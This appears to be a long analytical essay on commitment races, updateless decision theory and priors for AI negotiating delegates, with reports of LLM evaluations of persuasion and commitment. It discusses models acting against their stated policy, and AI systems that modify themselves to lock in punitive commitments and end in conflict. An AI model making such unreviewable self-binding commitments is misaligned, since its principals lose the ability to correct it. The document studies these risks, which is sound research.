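A principal might prefer a model that keeps to its policy because of how it reasons, without a surrounding program to enforce the policy. Testing for this requires distinguishing the views a model endorses from how it acts.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, including the transparent boxes. Some questions test capability and others test attitude. One capability question is whether someone about to face the transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask, a version of the earlier blindfold case. One attitude question is whether two exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper measures how similar two agents are by how often their answers match. Random answers match about 34 percent of the time.

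A model could answer every capability question correctly, favor the updateless answer on every attitude question, and still accept 95 when the demand came. The results from Sadab and colleagues give some reason to expect such gaps between a model's answers and its behavior. All 15 holders had the same instruction to keep the money, but their rates of refusing the opening request ranged from 27 to 100 percent. Fine-tuning on persuasion changed Qwen3-8B's behavior even though its instructions stayed the same. Holders were less likely to concede on turns when they identified an attempt at persuasion in their private reasoning. This is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the refusal, since a model may write down its reasons after it has in effect decided.

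A better test would have a model choose a policy before the talks, then start a new conversation in which following that policy leads to a worse result, and count how often the model still follows it. The negotiation experiments above measured only behavior, so they can't show how many models would endorse a policy and then abandon it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has started to test how models reason about commitments. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* says that its initial evaluations looked at whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but it gives no failure rates. Safe Pareto improvements are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. CLR is also building a benchmark of how well models understand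 these improvements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow for the evaluations and a rough standard for which behavior is unambiguously bad.

CLR's evaluations test for unwise commitments, which a test of firmness alone would miss. The small model that learned to refuse every request would easily pass that test, but its training never taught it to accept a genuine invoice.

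## The pressure to commit too early

So far only the buyer has had a policy, and the supplier has reacted to it. But a supplier can also send a delegate with a fixed policy. Suppose both sides know that the part costs 20 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the buyer commits to paying 20 and the supplier finds out before choosing its own policy, the buyer gains 80. If the supplier commits to charging 95 and the buyer finds out before choosing, the buyer gains only 5. If the buyer commits to 20 and the supplier to 95, neither knowing the other's policy, there is no sale. Each side would therefore like to commit before it learns what the other has done, even if this leaves it less time to work out a good policy.

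In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this pressure could lead advanced AI systems into disastrous commitments. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, because giving in has better consequences than resisting. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does.

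Reputation normally limits the advantage of committing first. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so even an agent that would otherwise give in may refuse. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes can be high enough, or the effects on reputation weak enough, that committing first is still worthwhile. These agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner.

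### What counts as first

In Kokotajlo's account, which commitment comes "first" depends on what the agents know about each other, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace, and its choices at any moment give way to the commitments it has learned of by then. A supplier that signs a contract on Monday but doesn't disclose it gains nothing over a buyer who fixes a policy on Wednesday without knowing about the contract. But a buyer who will fix its policy on Friday is effectively first if the supplier correctly foresees that policy and sets its price on Monday to suit it.

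Both sides can believe they are first. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, a comment on McClennen's work, Gibbard (1992) discusses a rule of evaluating each strategy as if one had chosen it first and the opponent had then responded. He applies the rule to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both follow the rule, they drive straight on and crash.

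Gibbard blames a confusion between two claims. A driver who thinks both players will reason correctly can accept "if I am going to drive straight, he expects it", but can't infer "if I were to drive straight, he would expect it and swerve". Gibbard compares the driver to someone good at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by stating the correct total. Whatever total he works out will be right, but he can't win more by writing down $130.

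The earlier formula *V*(*f*) assumes that the counterpart reacts to whichever policy the principal chooses. This is correct if the counterpart learns or foresees the policy before making its own choice. If the counterpart has already fixed its policy, a principal who uses the formula makes the same mistake as Gibbard's drivers.

Letting the parties read each other's programs doesn't settle who is first either. Gibbard imagines two robots playing *ampeh*, a Ghanaian game in which two players jump and land on one foot at the same moment. One player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If neither robot can randomize and each can see the other's program, they still can't both predict each other in time, because their feet would then have to both match and differ. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they only compare texts. A delegate that has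 to work out what a complicated program will do may not finish before it has to act.

### Many commitments at once

Schelling's house buyer used his bet to commit to a single price, whereas an agent that becomes updateless commits on every decision its policy covers, including how it will respond to threats it hasn't received and counterparts it hasn't met. Kokotajlo therefore compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and argues that agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible.

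No real agent can work out all the consequences of a commitment beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other agents' programs would do before it commits. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he hadn't actually been able to commit to anything. An AI system that can edit its own code may not be protected by the same inability to commit.

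### Chicken against a predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version of Chicken to show when an updateless agent should stand firm. A predictor moves first and either swerves or dares (drives straight on). Alice sees this move and then makes her own. The predictor perfectly foresees Alice's whole policy and picks its best response.

If Alice's policy is to dare whatever she sees, the predictor foresees that daring would cause a crash, so it swerves and Alice gets her best outcome, worth 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, the predictor dares, and Alice swerves and gets −1. The predictor moves first in time, but Alice's policy comes first in Kokotajlo's sense because the predictor reacts to it.

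Macé and colleagues then add a second type of predictor, which dares regardless of Alice's policy. A crash is worth −10 to Alice, and she can't tell in advance which type she faces. Let *p* be her prior probability that the predictor is of the second type.

| Alice's policy | Against a predictor that reacts | Against one that always dares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
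| Yield to a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Always daring is better when *p* is below 1/10, because Alice loses ten times as much in a crash as she does by yielding. If *p* is 0.05, she expects to lose 0.5 by always daring and 1 by yielding.

Suppose Alice chooses always to dare and then sees the predictor dare. A predictor that reacted to her policy would have swerved, so she can now be sure that she faces the other type. Her policy still tells her to drive on and take a certain loss of 10 instead of 1. (Macé and colleagues are chiefly interested in what Alice should do if the second type had never occurred to her, which is a problem about her prior.)

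The result also depends on perfect prediction. Suppose every predictor reacts, but foresees Alice's policy correctly only with probability *a*. If Alice always dares and the predictor is wrong, it dares too and they crash, so her policy is worth −10(1 − *a*). If she yields and the predictor is wrong, it swerves and she loses nothing, so yielding is worth −*a*. Always daring is better only if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent, whereas 55 percent was enough in counterfactual mugging.

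In an ordinary purchase, standing firm is much less risky. A buyer who knows that the part costs the supplier 20 and refuses a price of 95 gains 80 if the supplier reacts to this policy and nothing if the supplier never moves. Accepting gains 5 in either case. Refusing is therefore better unless more than about 94 percent of suppliers would never move. A single buyer should usually hold firm, but the supplier also has a strong reason to do so.

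Macé and colleagues call the second type "crazy", but a sensible party could behave the same way. It could make the same calculation as Alice, conclude that most counterparts will react to it, and commit to daring before it knows anything about her. If Alice and her counterpart both estimate *p* at 0.05 and both commit to always daring, each has become the type the other thought unlikely, and they crash.

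### Reasons not to think about the counterpart

Once a delegate has a fixed policy, it can safely read any message. Before that, anything the principal learns about the counterpart may affect which policy the principal chooses.

Suppose the buyer studies the supplier before writing a policy and discovers that the supplier's delegate demands 95 and never concedes. The buyer's best policy is then to accept 95, because a gain of 5 is better than nothing. If the supplier expects the buyer to do this research, it has good reason to send such a delegate. The buyer would have gained 80 by committing to 20 without looking, provided the supplier learned of that commitment while still free to react.

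Careful thought can have the same effect as research. If the buyer works out what a clever supplier would commit itself to, it has in effect run a rough simulation of the supplier, even without gathering any new facts. Decision theorists use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. In a commitment race, an agent may prefer not to reduce this uncertainty. A principal with an updateless delegate may therefore fear thinking about the counterpart before it has fixed its policy, even though it needn't fear the counterpart's messages. This is an earlier form of the refusal to listen that the updateless delegate was supposed to make unnecessary.

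The danger comes from learning what the counterpart has committed itself to. Learning the market price of copper, or the share of suppliers with high costs, is safe in this respect because those facts don't depend on how the buyer will respond. In practice, a principal may have trouble learning such facts without also learning about the counterpart's commitments. For example, a record of past sales that shows how common high costs are will also show how hard suppliers bargain.

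The post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that chooses its policy while its beliefs are still rough. The agent has to choose after its beliefs have become reasonably sensible but before it receives the critical information. The post calls this method "a dirty trick", partly because it depends on choosing that moment carefully. There may be no such moment if the agent finds out what its counterpart will do while it is still learning how bargaining works.

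### Learning everything first and deciding what to use later

The buyer might hope to avoid this trade-off by studying everything, including the supplier's commitments, and only then deciding which facts its policy should respond to, since it can know a fact without using it.

Suppose the buyer does this and learns that the supplier will never move from 95. If it uses everything it knows to decide whether its policy should respond to this, it will decide to respond, because responding gains 5 and not responding gains nothing. A supplier that foresaw this decision would have committed itself to 95, so the buyer has lost its advantage even though it never promised to use what it learned.

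To get a different answer, the buyer would need a rule for deciding which facts to use that doesn't depend on the supplier's commitment. The buyer would have to choose that rule before learning of the commitment, using its earlier, less informed beliefs. That is an updateless choice, with the same risk of being made too early. Adding another rule to decide when the first one applies would raise the same problem for the new rule. If the decision about which facts to use depends on what the agent has learned, a counterpart can exploit it. Otherwise, the agent has given up the benefit of learning for that decision.

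Organizations sometimes assign one group to gather information and another to make decisions. A buyer could have one team study metal prices and audits while another writes the policy, and forbid anyone to tell the second team what suppliers have demanded. This would help if the buyer knew beforehand which facts were safe to pass on. But whoever chooses those facts at the start may wrongly hold back one that would have shown the whole policy to be a mistake.

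The problem is more serious in some negotiations than in others. A buyer negotiating for a part can probably list most of the useful facts, and if it guesses wrong, it loses one sale. An AI system making lasting commitments toward other powerful systems could have many more relevant facts to consider and much more to lose.

### Two fixed demands

A simple game shows what happens when both sides commit. Two parties must divide 100. Each can either commit to demanding 60 before seeing what the other has done, or wait and respond. If only one commits, the other accepts the remaining 40. If both wait, they get 50 each. If both commit, their demands add up to 120 and neither gets anything.

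| | Other party waits | Other party commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 40 |
| Commit to 60 | 60 | 0 |

Let *s* be the probability that the other party waits. Committing is worth 60*s* on average, while waiting is worth 50*s* + 40(1 − *s*), so committing is better when *s* is above 0.8. If both parties put *s* at 0.85, each expects 51 from committing and 48.5 from waiting. Both therefore commit and get nothing, because each did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly expected the other to wait.

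Accurate beliefs would limit the damage in this game. If exactly one party in five commits, committing and waiting are both worth 48, so nobody has a reason to switch. Two committed parties then meet in only 4 percent of negotiations.

But a party that accepts 40 because the alternative is nothing would also accept 10, so a committed party has no reason to demand only 60. If committed parties demand 90, a party that waits gets only 10 against one of them, and committing is better whenever *s* is above 0.2. The two choices are equally good when four parties in five commit. In that case, 64 percent of negotiations fail, and each party gets 18 on average instead of 50, even though everyone's beliefs are accurate.

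Trusted hardware doesn't prevent this if it reveals each policy too late. Two firms might each seal a delegate in such hardware and then exchange attestations. If both delegates demand 60, credible attestations only confirm that the firms can't reach a deal. To avoid this, at least one firm would have to see the other's code before sealing its own, and each would prefer that the other wait.

Making both parties updateless doesn't end the race to commit first. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updateless agents still have a reason to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. If neither responds to the other's demand, they are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each has more reason to dare the more it expects the other to swerve. They may start from different priors, so each may expect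 the other to swerve.

### Two standards of fairness

Such a clash can happen without greed. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think for a while about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet, discover the difference, and end up locked in all-out war.

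Both solutions are respectable standards from bargaining theory. If failing to reach a deal leaves each side with zero, the Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions often, but not always, give the same division.

Suppose two firms can make a joint profit of $90 million, and the law prevents the second firm from taking more than $45 million. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the firms' gains, so it gives each firm 45. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the profit in proportion to the most each firm could gain, which is 90 for the first and 45 for the second, so it gives them 60 and 30. If the first firm's delegate holds to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second's to the Nash solution, they claim 60 and 45, or 105 in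 total.

Each delegate is asking only for what its own standard allows, but sees the other as trying to take 15 too much. If both have committed to refusing unfair demands, they lose the entire 90, and if they have also committed to punishing such demands, they lose more. A principal could have written either policy purely for protection.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

A natural objection is that any system clever enough to be dangerous could foresee such an outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit sooner than they otherwise would, when they may be less wise than they later become. Someone who has thought about commitment races for years may notice a danger that a newly built system hasn't considered. This reply is reasonable if the agent can bind itself that early. If its first commitments are easy to revoke, the agent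 can correct them later, but those commitments will also influence its counterparts less.

He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answers that AI systems may find it easier to bind themselves and to prove it, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about their reputations. People do fight costly conflicts, especially where no authority can stop them. A firm buying parts can fall back on courts, repeat business and other suppliers, so these differences matter most for systems that have none of those.

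A third objection is that an agent willing to commit itself in a hurry would also fall for other "act now before it's too late" arguments, and so would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The table above gives a reason to doubt it. An agent that calculates correctly from its prior can still commit itself because of one wrong belief about its counterparts, even if it isn't generally susceptible to urgent arguments.

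Another common answer is that everyone should ask only for a fair share and be more likely to reject a demand the more unfair it is. DiGiovanni argues that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if your counterpart chooses its policy as a best response to yours. He doubts the second condition because you aren't choosing your policy as a best response to your counterpart's, for fear of being exploited, and your counterpart may reason the same way.

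DiGiovanni doubts the first assumption because of how agents learn to bargain. Capable agents tend to converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem, but in bargaining, what works depends on the counterpart. A delegate trained against counterparts that give way easily will learn to demand a lot, while one trained against stubborn counterparts may learn to ask for half. Both could be well adapted to the counterparts they trained against and still fail to agree when they meet. Similarly, when Sadab and colleagues retrained small models, different transcripts pushed the models to opposite extremes.

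According to DiGiovanni, sharing a decision theory wouldn't be enough either. Two agents that aim to be updateless may still differ in how they describe the situation, what evidence they notice about each other, and how they approximate the ideal calculation. He adds that agents may face high-stakes bargaining well before they are extremely capable.

Some people reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to hurry, because it can do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that if the agent can also make its updatelessness credible, this might prevent careless commitments, such as those made without thinking of a reasonable compromise. But the two sides' demands could still be incompatible, because even a wiser past self could prefer to demand 60 and not react to the counterpart's demand.

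The argument so far rests on games and thought experiments, which show how a race to commit could happen but not how often it would, or how likely it is to end in conflict. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of counterparts will accept fair demands. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one, though in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

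### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, disputes that agents have to commit quickly. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the post, an agent has only two deadlines. It has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before its own reasoning takes too much compute for others to simulate. If an agent can put off looking at its counterpart, it can think for as long as it likes.

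This weakens the argument from time pressure, but the remedy is itself a way of refusing to listen. The agent may study everything except its counterpart, and it must avoid accidentally imagining the counterpart too accurately. The post's author soon became less sure that this was possible, and on April 13 put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. Under this solution, the buyer would have to write a policy without studying how suppliers bargain.

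The post also discusses agents so simple that they resemble rocks with an ultimatum attached. Nobody can negotiate with a rock, so giving in may seem the only sensible response. The author argued that real agents of this kind would be either too stupid to have any power or created by cleverer agents, in which case one should deal with the creator.

On April 16 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the post's argument. Suppose an agent refuses unfair demands but makes an exception for a party that turned itself into a rock before realizing that anyone would make this exception. The exception helps the agent when it meets such a party, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it excludes everyone it influenced. But if agents adopt this exception, becoming a rock benefits parties that do it without knowing that it will, and the race to commit may start again.

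A commenter on the post replied that refusing a rock still punishes the earlier decision to create one. If unfair agents create most rocks to hide behind, others will learn to refuse all rocks, and there will be no gain in creating one. The author thought this might be a better account than the original, but was less certain that races would end fairly. This deterrent also works only if the rock's creator foresees the refusal to some extent. A supplier that signs its contract without thinking about the buyer won't be deterred by how the buyer would respond.

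The author still thought that the post's method of graded punishment might keep a small conflict from becoming a disaster. In its example, two parties each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment increases the other, but both soon level off, leaving each party with 47 percent. Asking for too much leaves a party worse off under this rule. If one party demands 60 percent and the other 50, they end up with 40 and 30 percent, respectively.

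Graded punishment is therefore better than losing everything, but the losses grow as the demands move apart. The rule destroys three times the amount by which the combined demands exceed the total. Two parties that both demand 60 percent keep 20 percent each, and two that both demand two-thirds keep nothing. Under this rule, the two firms with different standards of fairness keep $30 million and $15 million, so a disagreement over $15 million destroys half of the $90 million they could have shared.

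## Which beliefs the policy is chosen from

Two buyers can reason in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether their delegates should listen, because they start from different priors. In the supplier example, the buyer believed that a quarter of suppliers had high costs. Let *h* now stand for that probability, and let *f* again be the chance that a low-cost supplier can forge the invoice. A genuine invoice is worth 30 to the buyer and a forged one costs it 50, so listening pays if

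30*h* > 50*f*(1 − *h*)

(This applies for *h* up to 5/8. Beyond that, the buyer would rather offer 70 to everyone than 20.)

Suppose one low-cost supplier in ten can forge the invoice. Listening then breaks even at *h* = 1/7, or about 14 percent. A buyer who estimates *h* at 0.10 expects listening to cost 1.5 a deal, so its best policy is to refuse to listen. A buyer who estimates *h* at 0.25 expects to gain 3.75 a deal by listening, so it listens. If the true figure is 0.25, the first buyer loses an average of 3.75 a deal by not listening, and if it is 0.10, the second loses an average of 1.5 by listening.

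| Share of low-cost suppliers who can forge | Listening pays if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 45% |

Better evidence makes the prior matter less. If fewer than one in fifteen low-cost suppliers can forge the invoice, both buyers listen. If no supplier can forge it, a buyer listens no matter how rare it thinks high costs are.

An updateless policy can also correct a mistaken prior, provided the prior allowed for the mistake. Suppose a buyer gives an 80 percent chance to a market where a tenth of suppliers have high costs, and a 20 percent chance to one where a quarter do. Its average *h* is 0.13, so its delegate starts out deaf. But high-cost suppliers refuse an offer of 20, and under this prior three refusals in the first ten deals would raise *h* to about 0.18. The best policy therefore tells the delegate to start accepting invoices if that happens.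 The buyer can write this down before the first deal and never reconsider it. A buyer who was certain that *h* was 0.10 would write no such instruction and would put any number of refusals down to bad luck. (The instruction is safe only if each supplier deals once. A low-cost supplier with a forged invoice could otherwise refuse 20 now in order to collect 70 later.)

### How early to fix the prior

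So far, the prior has meant the principal's beliefs before the talks, without specifying how much the principal has learned by then. Suppose the buyer puts *h* at 0.10 on Monday. On Wednesday it reads a survey of suppliers' costs and raises *h* to 0.25. On Thursday it hears that this supplier's delegate always demands 95 and never concedes.

If the buyer fixes its policy on Monday, it ignores invoices. If it waits until Wednesday, it accepts invoices but still refuses to pay 95, and if it waits until Thursday, it pays 95. Wednesday is the best day because the buyer can then use the survey, which concerns facts that don't depend on its policy, without using Thursday's news, which may concern a commitment made to exploit that policy.

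A principal that writes its own policy can choose when to write it, if the facts happen to arrive in a convenient order. The choice is harder for a delegate that works out its own responses by asking what it would have committed to at some earlier time. According to the post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, people who work on updateless decision theory (UDT) disagree about how early that time should be. On the strongest view, it should be before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then choose a policy knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

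The agent could instead start from the beliefs it has when it knows the basic facts about the world. According to the post, it can't make all its commitments at that moment because no agent has enough computing power to think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it would have wanted.

The post's preferred agent chooses its policy using everything it currently knows, as the buyer does on Wednesday. It should do about as well as an updateless agent against predictors it expected to meet. The post acknowledges that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent that can modify itself freely as soon as it starts running may lock in a policy when it still knows almost nothing.

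### Uncertainty about calculations

A prior can also include beliefs about things the agent could in principle calculate, such as the trillionth digit of pi. A predictor could base a counterfactual mugging on whether that digit is odd or even, instead of on a coin flip. An agent that is updateless about logic as well as observations pays even after it has calculated the digit and knows it has lost. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that such an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

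*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defends updateless decision theory but describes the same problem, and calls the prior of such an agent "terrible". It starts from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as more computing time becomes available. At first, these probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent hasn't had time to make them consistent, so a policy chosen from them would be more or less arbitrary.

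A buyer could run into a mild version of this. Suppose it estimates *h* with a cost model that takes an hour to run, and the estimate after one minute is 0.10. A buyer who fixes its policy at that point refuses to listen, even if the finished calculation gives 0.25. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the policy chosen from such rough beliefs also specifies how to use the results of a longer calculation. The buyer would then accept invoices if the finished calculation gives an *h* above 1/7. This requires the early beliefs to be good enough to show that the later result deserves trust.

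Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to examine which facts an updateless agent can safely use. The loser pays $10 and the winner gets $100. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the predictor shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts.

Suppose the predictor decides whether to award the prize based only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of losing is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over what the agent would do after every possible run of practice tosses, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw, just as it would with a fair coin. So the updateless agent acts as if it had learned from the tosses exactly when the predictor takes those particular tosses into account.

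As in the first case, the supplier also knows the published price of copper, so the policy can use it freely. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat the results of calculations the same way, but they haven't found a satisfactory method. One obstacle is that it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind just by thinking. An earlier attempt with Martín Soto produced a version of updateless decision theory for such agents, but they say it isn't very good.

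### Updating on computations but not on observations

A simpler proposal is for the agent to update on everything it calculates but stay updateless about everything it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so this removes the worst feature of the race to commit. It still pays when a predictor's bet is on a coin toss, but not when the bet is on a digit of pi that it has already calculated. Bets of the second kind may be rare, though, and an agent that saw one coming could bind itself in some other way.

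One objection is that the two kinds of knowledge are not clearly distinct. If a supplier sends the delegate a mathematical proof, the delegate observes a document and learns a fact of logic from it. Philosophers following W. V. Quine have long doubted that truths of logic can be cleanly separated from truths about the world. Limiting the rule to calculations that the agent carries out itself would settle most cases.

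A more serious difficulty is that the supplier's policy may be a program, so the buyer can learn of a demand for 95 by calculating what the program does. A buyer that updates on calculations then gives in, just as it would after researching the supplier. The proposal works well if all capable agents refrain from exploiting one another's calculations, but they may start from different priors and commit before they agree on that norm.

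Binding itself in some other way doesn't fully protect the agent either, because it has to decide on the commitment before it has done much thinking, so it again relies on its early beliefs. The proposal is probably good enough for a buyer of parts, since the buyer can calculate costs and odds as carefully as it likes without running the supplier's program.

### When a broad prior prevents learning

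In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Abram Demski argues that updateless agents may fail to learn even when they have plenty of evidence. His first example is a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor tosses the coin only once but comes back every week. If the agent loses the toss, the predictor asks for $100 each week. If it wins, it receives $10,000 for each week in which the predictor foresees that it would have paid after losing.

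An updateless agent that pays in the first week keeps paying, because the trade is equally good every week when judged by its prior. After two years it has given up more than $10,000 to benefit a world it has long known doesn't exist. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the bet was on a digit of pi.

One commenter on the post thought it was fine to go on paying, and another saw little difference between the example and a single mugging that asks for a recurring payment. Demski came to think that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him, and that a second example is better.

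In that example, the agent's prior gives it an even chance of ending up in Lizard World or on Earth. The lizards like updateful behavior for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy is to behave that way. The agent finds itself on Earth and meets the usual predictor. A policy of refusing to pay would earn the reward in Lizard World, so the agent refuses if the reward is large enough. Overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth makes no difference, because the agent still weighs the two worlds by its prior.

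Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of Lizard World is enough to make the agent refuse to pay the predictor, if paying is worth $450 on average and the lizards offer more than about $450,000. This worries Demski because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange possibilities. In Dai's urn example, the agent could learn from each draw because its predictions after one sequence of balls had no effect on its score after another, whereas here what the agent does on Earth affects its reward in Lizard World.

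The same thing could happen to a buyer. Suppose its prior gives a 2 percent chance of trading in a region where an association pays 500 to any buyer whose delegate would ignore invoices everywhere. Accepting invoices in the ordinary region gains 3.75 a deal. Under the prior, for a single deal, accepting invoices is worth 0.98 × 3.75, or about 3.7, and ignoring them everywhere is worth 0.02 × 500, or 10. The delegate therefore ignores invoices even after it learns that it is in the ordinary region and that nobody will ever pay it the 500.

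Ordinary, updateful agents can also be misled by strange possibilities. A commenter gave the example of an agent whose prior makes it likely that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence, or feedback from the people training the agent, can at least lower the probability an updateful agent gives to such a god. Neither affects an updateless agent's choice, which depends only on how likely Lizard World was under the prior.

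### Requiring the agent to learn eventually

Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At time *t*, the agent is updateless with respect to the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time *s*(*t*), and *s*(*t*) grows without limit as *t* does. The agent can therefore ignore a fact for a while, but it eventually takes every fact into account. It pays the weekly predictor for some time and then stops. In the Lizard World example, it eventually accepts that it lives on Earth.

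The condition leaves the length of the delay open. With no delay, the agent is updateful. Demski wants a delay long enough for an agent that meets many predictors, each with a fresh coin, to learn that paying is a good policy. He uses the condition to show that standard examples of updateless choice assume the agent has learned what situation it is in, which updateless decision theory doesn't guarantee. He doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy the condition.

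The alternative is to keep the theory as it is and restrict the prior, so that what the agent does in one world can have only a limited effect on its rewards in others. But this limit might not hold in the real world, in which case the agent would be deluding itself.

A third idea is to treat the possible worlds as parties that bargain with one another. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will make five visits, asking for $100 or awarding $10,000 each time. Demski multiplies the agent's final wealth in the two worlds, as the Nash bargaining solution does, instead of averaging it. If the agent never pays, it has $500 in both worlds. If it always pays, it has nothing in the world where the predictor asks for money, so the product is zero. The product is highest when the agent pays twice, which leaves it with $300 in one world and $20,500 in the other. Demski presents this as a toy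 calculation, but it illustrates the idea that one world shouldn't have to make unlimited sacrifices for another.

A firm could apply Eventual Learning by revising its delegate's policy every quarter, using only data that is at least three months old. Nothing a supplier says could then affect the deal under discussion, yet a mistake about *h* wouldn't last for years. This protects the firm less against a supplier that expects to return, because such a supplier can refuse reasonable offers now to influence a later policy.

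### Whether an agent can distrust its own prior

In Demski's post, an imaginary critic objects that an updateless agent departs from the best choice in its actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes it disregard that reason. The critic asks by what standard the agent could reject its prior as bad, since from the agent's own point of view the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give.

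Demski answers that an agent can expect other beliefs to be better than its own without knowing what they are. Alice may think that Bob is better informed than she is, or that she will know more next year. The critic replies that Alice could treat those better beliefs as one more observation and plan for it in advance. In principle she could, but her present beliefs would have to cover every form the better beliefs might take, and those beliefs may be larger and more detailed than anything she can now represent.

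Demski also asks the critic to imagine programming an updateless AI that has the right goals but no prior. The critic would give it the prior that humans have, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose there are two candidates, and acting on a mixture of them would lead to disaster. The AI could find out which one is correct, and the critic agrees that it should use what it finds. Demski concludes that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse, and that they should therefore be willing to update on that question even if they are updateless about others.

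A commenter on the post doubted that this kind of updating is any safer than other kinds. Facts about which beliefs an agent endorses are part of the world, and a counterpart could exploit an agent that responds to them just as it exploits one that responds to threats. Demski was willing to assume that this exploitation doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory behaves fairly sensibly when it does. That assumption seems reasonable for developing a theory, but in a negotiation the counterpart has an incentive to exploit the agent in this way.

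The critic also claims that an agent that isn't fully updateless would want to modify itself to become so. In 2024 Demski replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't also want to modify themselves. Demski and colleagues have since given some basic proofs, which they describe as sketches. If the world rewards agents only for their outward behavior, not for how they reason, every policy that involves self-modification has the same value as some policy without it. An agent that chooses among whole policies therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the proof measures value by the agent's own prior, so it applies equally to an agent whose prior is terrible.

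### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can be wrong because it leaves out a possibility, and the probabilities in it won't reveal the omission. A buyer who thinks high costs are unlikely is uncertain about them, but a buyer who has never thought of a certain kind of cost is unaware of it, so that buyer's policy includes no response to it. Coming to conceive of such a possibility is called awareness growth. The usual rules for updating don't cover it because the prior gave the possibility no probability to update.

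Macé and colleagues devised their version of Chicken for this problem. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves, −1 if she gives way, and −10 in a crash. Suppose she believes every predictor reacts to her policy, and has never thought of one that dares regardless. She commits to daring whatever she sees, certain that the predictor will swerve. The predictor then dares, and she only then realizes that some predictors might dare whatever her policy is.

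A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan and ignores the new possibility. This keeps its behavior consistent over time, but it leads Alice to crash. The agent may also discover a rule of the game that forbids its next planned move, in which case its plan no longer specifies what to do.

An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given all the possibilities it now knows about. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. After seeing the predictor dare, an updateful Alice would conclude that she was facing an unconditional darer and swerve. An open-minded Alice instead asks how likely such predictors should have seemed before the game. Yielding becomes the better policy at 10 percent, so she still drives on if she decides on 5 percent but swerves if she decides on 50 percent.

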